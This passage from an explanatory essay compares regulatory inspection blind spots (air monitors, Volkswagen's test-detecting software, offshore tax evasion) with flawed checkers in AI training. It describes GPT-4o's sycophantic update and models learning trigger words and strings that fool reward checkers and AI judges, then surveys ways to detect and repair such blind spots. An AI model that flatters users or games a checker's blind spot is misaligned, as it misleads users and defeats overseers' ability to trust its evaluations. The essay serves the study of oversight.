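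Together, these checks are strong evidence that people were responding to the monitors. The last check also suggests that they were cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to unmonitored ones. The gap was small on average, but it was over 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual standard, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. People seem to have cut pollution mainly when a bad reading could have put their county in breach of the law.

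Zou found that local governments may have contributed to the gap through the warnings they issue when they expect bad air, which ask the public to drive less and save energy. A warning was about 10% more likely to start on a monitored day, which amounts to roughly 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. The extra warnings cannot account for the whole gap, and the satellite data don't show which factories, if any, changed their output.

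A later investigation found larger gaps but is less convincing. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covered 2014 to 2020 and reported that pollution was about 9% higher when monitors on a three-day schedule were off, and 4% higher when daily monitors were off. Zou had found a gap of less than 0.3% for three-day monitors, too small to distinguish from chance. The evaluation's result for six-day monitors, which Zou had studied most closely, was inconclusive.

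The inspectors compared averages without adjusting for weather or season or excluding wildfires. In their site-by-site results, 151 sites on intermittent schedules had significantly worse air when monitoring was off, and only 17 when it was on. For daily sites, the numbers were 22 and 24, which gives little reason to suspect a general pattern among them. The EPA said that its own analyses did not support the findings, but did not share them with the inspectors. The EPA Office of Inspector General did not accuse any particular site of cheating. The EPA nevertheless stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024, though anyone who knows one date on a fixed six-day cycle can work out the rest.

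### Cars that recognised the test

Zou mentions Volkswagen's emissions scandal as another case where polluters could anticipate the inspection. Regulators tested new cars by running them on laboratory rollers through a standard pattern of speeds. In 2015, the EPA announced that some of Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised this test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

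The laboratory equipment measured exhaust emissions correctly during the test, but it was wrong to assume that the same car would behave the same way elsewhere. Repeating the test would have produced more good results, and testing on randomly chosen days would not have helped, because the software responded to the test itself, whatever the day. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions when they put portable equipment in cars and measured the exhaust while driving.

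The gap was far larger than in Zou's data, probably because the software could switch automatically in every car without inconveniencing the driver. By contrast, a county that wants cleaner air on a particular day has to persuade many people to change their plans.

### When ChatGPT's users liked the wrong thing

In the cases so far, people knew or could have guessed what the inspectors would miss. A ChatGPT update from April 2025 is closer to what happens when a learner is trained on approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

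Among other changes, OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

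Before the release, the company had reason to think the update was good. The update generally did well on standard tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the standard tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the user trial did not collect the information that would have revealed it.

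Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results, and it released the update because users liked it. It now says this was the wrong decision and that the testers had noticed a "blind spot" in its other measures.

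The trial with users was a weak check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just added the same kind of rating to the reward. Any flattery that the new reward encouraged would therefore have looked like an improvement in the trial. OpenAI does not spell out this problem.

This is the best case here of a deployed model drifting towards what its inspectors wrongly approve of, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and it did not report retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the problem went away. It describes its explanation as an early assessment, and the update combined several changes. Users' approval was also not always a mistake about the facts, since someone may enjoy flattery while knowing that it is flattery.

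### Planning and selection

Taxpayers can work out where a blind spot is. Before filing a false return, they can hire a lawyer, learn what auditors check and set up a company abroad. Guyton and colleagues found public records of 178 prosecutions for offshore evasion, and in at least 78% of them the taxpayer had used a shell company, a trust or a similar structure to hold the money. These are probably extreme cases, but setting up such a structure takes deliberate planning.

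Concealment also costs money, which helps to explain why it is concentrated among the rich. In Guyton and colleagues' model, a taxpayer can pay a fixed sum to make evasion harder to detect. This is a version of the earlier condition for an author who must use resources to reach a blind spot. A scheme that costs $50,000 to set up is worthwhile for someone who would save $5 million in tax, but not for someone who would save $5,000. Frequent audits of the rich make such a scheme even more attractive if the auditors can't detect the evasion it hides.

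A learner pays no such fee, but it must first find the blind spot by trial and error. A ten-step scheme that brings no reward until the last step may be easy for a tax lawyer to devise and very hard for a learner to discover. However, training can also reinforce a habit that no person would have thought of trying, such as writing "Certainly" before doing a sum. The 96% miss rate for foreign accounts is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a learner would find a gap of the same size.

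People also act on what they expect to happen. The counties in Zou's data made an effort when they were close to the legal limit and relaxed otherwise. Tens of thousands of taxpayers came forward once they saw that banks were handing over records, and many did so before any auditor had found their accounts. A learner that training has pushed into a blind spot has no comparable reason to leave it early.

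## Telling the two kinds of error apart and repairing each

The tax auditors' mistakes came to light because thousands of people later disclosed what they had hidden. Organisations that train or use AI systems can't count on similar disclosures. They can't rely on their inspectors' reports either, since Ruth, whose authors are careful, and Simon, whose authors are careless, both report nothing. Someone has to test the inspectors by planting faults for them to find or by comparing several verdicts on the same work.

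### Planting known faults

Programmers were already testing reviewers in the 1970s by adding known bugs to a program, keeping a secret list of them and counting how many the reviewer found. The idea came from a radar system that used planted signals to keep its operators alert. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted bugs, and real bugs are equally easy to find, the reviewer has probably found about 70% of the real ones too. If the reviewer found 35 real bugs, there were probably about 50, and about 15 remain.

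This total doesn't distinguish random misses from systematic ones. If 6 of the 20 planted bugs are timing bugs, Ruth and Simon will both miss about 6. The tester has to count misses separately for each kind of bug, and then a few bugs of each kind can be enough. With the earlier inspection rate of 10% and penalty of 20, authors comply as long as the reviewer catches at least half of each kind. A reviewer who catches half of all timing bugs would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time, so five straight misses are a serious warning. Proving that a reviewer catches almost none takes many more misses, because someone who caught 5% of timing bugs would still miss 59 in a row about one time in twenty.

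The weakness of this method is that it can only test for faults the tester has thought of. If all 20 planted bugs are ordinary, Simon finds them all and appears perfect. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured the error rates of several reward models by altering the numbers in correct answers to mathematics problems. One model accepted only 2.0% of the altered answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. A learner doesn't usually go wrong by changing a number in a correct solution, so the 2.0% may not apply to the mistakes that training produces. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the learner's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training.

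A tester can also change one feature of an output without changing its quality. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which researchers rewrote correct answers in mathematically identical forms. Depending on the settings, widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. In another study in their survey, researchers trained a model against an AI judge, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they reworded the model's answers. Unlike planting faults, rewording doesn't require the tester to guess which phrases raise the judge's scores, but it can't reveal a blind spot unrelated to wording.

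### Inspecting the same work twice

Repetition can separate random from systematic misses even when the tester has no idea what the trigger is. Suppose a reviewer sees the same set of faulty changes on two occasions and has forgotten the first. Ruth misses 30% each time, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% both times. Simon misses the same 30% both times. In general,

share missed twice − (average miss rate)² = variance of the miss rate across faults

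The result is 0 for Ruth, about 0.11 for Clara, who misses 80% of timing bugs and few others, and 0.21 for Simon.

The tester still has to know that the changes are faulty, because a perfect reviewer's verdicts would be just as consistent as Simon's. Repetition is also useless for deterministic checkers, such as the programming tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.

### Estimating what two inspectors both missed

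Capture-recapture needs no planted faults. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in the next catch. Since 1992, software engineers have applied the same method to inspections, with bugs as the animals and each inspector's findings as a catch. If two inspectors find n₁ and n₂ bugs, and b of these are the same, the estimated total is

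N = n₁ × n₂ / b

The formula assumes that the inspectors work independently and that all bugs are equally easy to find. The second inspector should then find the same share of the first inspector's bugs as of all bugs. Suppose Ruth and a colleague each miss 30% of bugs at random, and both inspect a program with 100 bugs. On average each finds 70, 49 of which the other also finds, so the estimated total is 70 × 70 / 49 = 100. Together they have found 91 different bugs, and the formula correctly implies that 9 are left.

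The next table compares this pair with two reviewers like Clara and two like Simon. In each case, 30 of the 100 bugs are timing bugs.

| Pair | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated number left | Actual number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two like Ruth | 70 | 49 | 100 | 9 | 9 |
| Two like Clara | 70 | 60 | 82 | 2 | 20 |
| Two like Simon | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 30 |

The two inspectors like Simon agree perfectly, so the formula implies that they have found everything. A fault that neither inspector can see adds nothing to n₁, n₂ or b. If the program had another 40 or even 4,000 bugs that Ruth and her colleague could never see, the estimate would still be 100. The method for estimating missed tax evasion has the same limitation.

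Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several versions of the method on real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. This should help with reviewers like Clara, who catch a timing bug now and then, but it can't help with Simon's blind spot, because a defect with no chance of detection never appears in the data.

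In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, and proposed a correction based on experience. Such a correction can account for a blind spot only if earlier faults of that kind were eventually found some other way.

The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a problem in ecology, where errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. Wrong rejections have the same effect in code review. If Ruth and her colleague each reported 10 imaginary bugs that the other didn't, the estimate would rise from 100 to about 131.

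Even a rough capture-recapture estimate can be useful. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) cite a review that found software inspections catch only 57% of defects on average. In their simulations, using one version of the formula to decide when to reinspect a document led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

### Repairs for random error

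An independent second check reduces a random miss rate of 30% to 9%, and a third reduces it to 2.7%. These figures assume that an output fails if any inspector objects to it, so each added inspector also increases wrong rejections. If each inspector rejects 5% of good work, Youden's J (the share of bad work caught minus the share of good work rejected) rises from 0.65 with one inspector to 0.81 with two and 0.83 with three, then falls to 0.81 with four.

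A second check catches far fewer of the mistakes that inspectors share. Sending a change back to Simon, or to anyone else with his blind spot, still catches none of its timing bugs. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe an experiment in which two inspectors did significantly better than one, but four did little better than two. If the misses had been random and independent, the extra two should have caught many of the remaining defects. A plausible explanation is that the inspectors were missing many of the same ones.

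In training, developers could also collect more verdicts of the same quality. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by training two small models on school mathematics, with random errors planted in the verdicts, and varying the number of answers per question. More answers did not close the accuracy gap between models trained on noisy verdicts and those trained on correct ones. Developers may therefore do better to spend money on checking each answer more carefully than on collecting more verdicts of the same quality.

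If developers know the error rates, they can correct the reward instead. Let m be the rate of wrong acceptance and r the rate of wrong rejection, and count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. El Mansouri and colleagues use the formula

corrected reward = (verdict − m) / J

If inspectors pass 30% of bad outputs (m) and fail 10% of good ones (r), J is 0.6, so a pass gets a reward of about 1.17 and a fail gets −0.5. Good outputs then receive 1 on average and bad outputs receive 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect inspector would give, although any single verdict may still be wrong.

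The correction widens the gaps between outputs' average rewards without changing their order. This matters when a KL penalty limits the learner or the training budget is fixed. Plain GRPO cancels the correction because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, so El Mansouri and colleagues replace that divisor with an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. With correct verdicts, it reached 74.3% on school mathematics. With 40% wrong acceptances and 50% wrong rejections, it reached 48.4% without the correction and 56.3% with it. Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected noisy verdicts (71.0%) than with clean ones (65.7%). They suggest that the correction also stops the model from fitting its training data too closely, but chance variation between runs could also explain the difference.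 With real reward models, the largest gain was 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed a similar correction and another that needs only the rate of wrong rejection. A simple set of weights shows why one rate can be enough. Suppose each passed output gets a weight of r and each failed output gets −(1 − r). The average weights are then

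good output: (1 − r)r − r(1 − r) = 0

bad output: mr − (1 − m)(1 − r) = −J

Training on these weights discourages bad outputs whatever m is, as long as J is positive. During training, a small AI model rechecks about 10% of the answers the main checker rejects, to estimate r. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

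Correcting for an average error rate makes a blind spot worse. Simon wrongly accepts 30% of the original mix of bugs and never rejects good work, so after the correction a pass is scored 1 and a fail about −0.43. The shortcut that always leaves a timing bug still scores 1, while the careful way, which works 62% of the time, now averages about 0.46. This widens the gap between them from 0.38 to 0.54, and in the earlier multiplicative model the shortcut would catch up with the careful way after about 13 updates instead of 18. Knowing the error rate inside the blind spot wouldn't help, because J is zero there and the formula divides by J.

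Gupta and Joshi found only one relevant test. In it, wrong answer keys followed the model's own typical mistakes, and the correction based on wrong rejections failed even with the true error rates. None of the studies they surveyed had tried either correction against a wrong acceptance that the learner can trigger.

### Repairs for a blind spot somebody has found

Once people know about a blind spot, they can train the inspector to recognise it or add a test for it. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that accepted answers containing certain meaningless strings of text. After researchers retrained the judge on the strings they had found, it wrongly accepted an average of 42 answers per training run instead of 655, and the runs that had previously collapsed no longer did. But a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judge between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

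Repairs can take little work when the faults are concentrated in a few places. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the expected wrong acceptances.

### Changing who inspects

Nobody can retrain an inspector to see a fault that nobody has noticed, but a manager can change who inspects without knowing what each person misses. Suppose bad outputs in a certain region used to pass every time. If the manager now sends each output to one of k inspectors at random, and only one of them can see faults in that region, a bad output there has a 1/k chance of being caught when it is inspected.

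For an author who gains g from a violation, with an inspection rate p and a penalty f, this is enough if

pf/k ≥ g, or k ≤ pf/g

In the running example, p is 10%, f is 20 and g is 1, so there can be at most two inspectors. Raising the inspection rate to 25% would allow five. No inspection rate or penalty could deter Simon's authors from leaving timing bugs, so random assignment makes both of these tools work again. If every inspector also rejects a share r of good work, the limit becomes

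k ≤ 1/(g/(pf) + r)

With r at 5% and the inspection rate back at 10%, the limit is about 1.8, and even two inspectors are too many.

The condition is different for a learner whose only reward is the verdict. Training favours honest work if it passes more often than work in the blind spot, which now passes 1 − 1/k of the time. If honest attempts succeed a share s of the time and every inspector judges them correctly, this requires

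k < 1/(1 − s)

The maximum number of inspectors is two at a success rate of 62% and nine at 90%. The planted trigger that worked half the time, which the models in the arithmetic experiments didn't exploit, was equivalent to having two inspectors.

The author must not be able to tell who will inspect the work. If one person inspects every database change, an author that learns can pick up that person's habits on database questions, even if the manager assigns everything else at random.

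Random assignment also helps the manager find blind spots. Each inspector gets a similar mix of work, so large differences in their rejection rates must come from the inspectors. If timing bugs are the only fault in 20% of changes, an inspector who sees them will have a rejection rate about 20 percentage points higher than colleagues who don't. The manager then has to find out whether that inspector is perceptive or overzealous, as with the tax auditors who find the most.

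### When the whole panel has the same blind spot

If none of the k inspectors can see the region, the chance of detection is zero, not 1/k. Developers who use AI judges might hope to avoid this by choosing models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people.

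The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the method had access to the right answers.

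Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since people disagreed about many of the sentence pairs. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different task, in which the judges chose the better of two answers.

The number of effective votes describes the panel's average behaviour, but random assignment can catch a mistake only if at least one judge gets that item right. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so random assignment among them would never catch those mistakes. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. On another 659 items, some but not all of the judges were right, so a randomly assigned judge would have at least a one-in-nine chance of giving the correct verdict.

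Using judges from different companies may not make their errors much more varied. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Leading models shared fewer errors with weaker open-weight models, although adding the weaker ones didn't always make the majority vote more accurate. A judge that is worse on average can still be useful in a rotation if it catches errors the others miss.

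### Using a trusted checker some of the time

Developers may have access to a much better inspector, such as a panel of experts, that is too slow or expensive to judge everything. Egashira and colleagues simulated this in their arithmetic experiments by alternating between the flawed checker and the correct one.

Using the correct checker for one training step in ten was enough to turn plateaus into delays. For the trigger word "python", which had made accuracy collapse, one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it took one step in two.

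A right answer can contain "Certainly", so the correct checker doesn't discourage the word, but it rejects almost every answer with "python". If it judges a share t of the steps, answers with "python" pass about 1 − t of the time, while ordinary answers pass as often as they are right. With t at 10%, ordinary answers do better only if they are right more than 90% of the time, which is about the best these models ever managed. With t at 50%, they only need to be right more than 50% of the time. This calculation is rough, but it agrees with the results.

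In most runs, the models kept using the trigger anyway. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the flawed checker eventually accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. From then on, the models could learn about arithmetic only from the steps with the correct checker. Occasional expert review can therefore restore the quality of the work without removing the habits that fool the regular inspector, and the developers would still need the experts to make further progress.

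### Giving human reviewers an AI assistant

An AI assistant could point out faults that a person would miss, but the person may adopt the assistant's mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, includes AI help for human raters but warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had online workers judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a typical worker and 80.6% for the workers' majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers'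 verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing workers the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only one that significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's own verdict was right, this raised workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they did about as well as without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong.

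Showing people the AI's verdict effectively replaces some of their errors with the AI's, which makes their judgments less independent of the AI's. Showing only the evidence gives people something to check without telling them what to conclude. When several workers judged each difficult sentence this way, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

The benefit didn't last. By a later round, the workers had more practice, and an unassisted worker was right 82.7% of the time. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help at all. An organisation would have to keep testing whether its assistant still helps.

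Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure also means that nobody checks its confident verdicts. Based on the published accuracy figures, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person reviewed, which is roughly three-quarters of all the errors left in the arrangement with 91.3% accuracy. A model trained on the combined verdicts would be rewarded for producing false sentences that the AI confidently accepts, because no person would see them. Sending experts a random sample of the confident verdicts would give them some chance of catching such sentences.

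### Letting a debater overrule people

All these repairs need an inspector who can see the fault at least sometimes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), by Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI, proposes a method that does not need one. The method applies to debates between AI systems, in which people judge the deciding points.

Irving assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may pick a share ε of all possible questions and change people's answers to them however he likes.

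Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 10 answers. If people are wrong about 10 questions and Alice builds a false argument on those errors, Bob can correct all of them and Alice loses. Bob can also use this power to attack true statements. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, he can reverse it. But if she has 25 independent pieces of evidence and needs a majority, he can reverse 10 and she still has 15. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors of this size. Irving is less sure what happens when their abilities are limited.

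Bob must also not overrule too many answers, so Irving suggests saving a copy of him, called Cliff, after the debaters have seen the statement but before the debate begins. Cliff returns to this saved state each time he decides whether to overrule a question, so he can't adjust his choices as the debate goes on. The organisers test him on a sample of questions to check that he rejects no more than the agreed share. However, Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

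Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that nobody can measure ε by experiment when many of the important questions have no known right answers to compare with people's. Irving replied that extra resources, such as larger teams, more expertise and more time, sometimes produce more accurate answers. Comparing these with ordinary answers would give some idea of ε, provided the organisers also know what mix of questions to measure it on. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It would set ε near the highest value at which debates still produce useful work, whether or not people's real error rate is higher.

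Dai also objected that Bob may be too powerful. Suppose we replace the people with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of the questions about all programs, so Bob can overrule the oracle's answer to every one of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle, even though the oracle is never wrong. Dai noted that this assumes Bob chooses which answers to overrule after hearing the statement, as he does in the version with Cliff.

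How serious this is depends on which questions count towards Bob's limit. If the limit applies to the natural distribution (the questions people ordinarily face), it is fairly plausible that people seldom err, but Bob can overrule all the evidence on any narrow subject. If it applies to the induced distribution (the questions that trained debaters raise), Bob can't overrule everything relevant to a typical debate, but people's error rate is also most likely to exceed ε on those questions.
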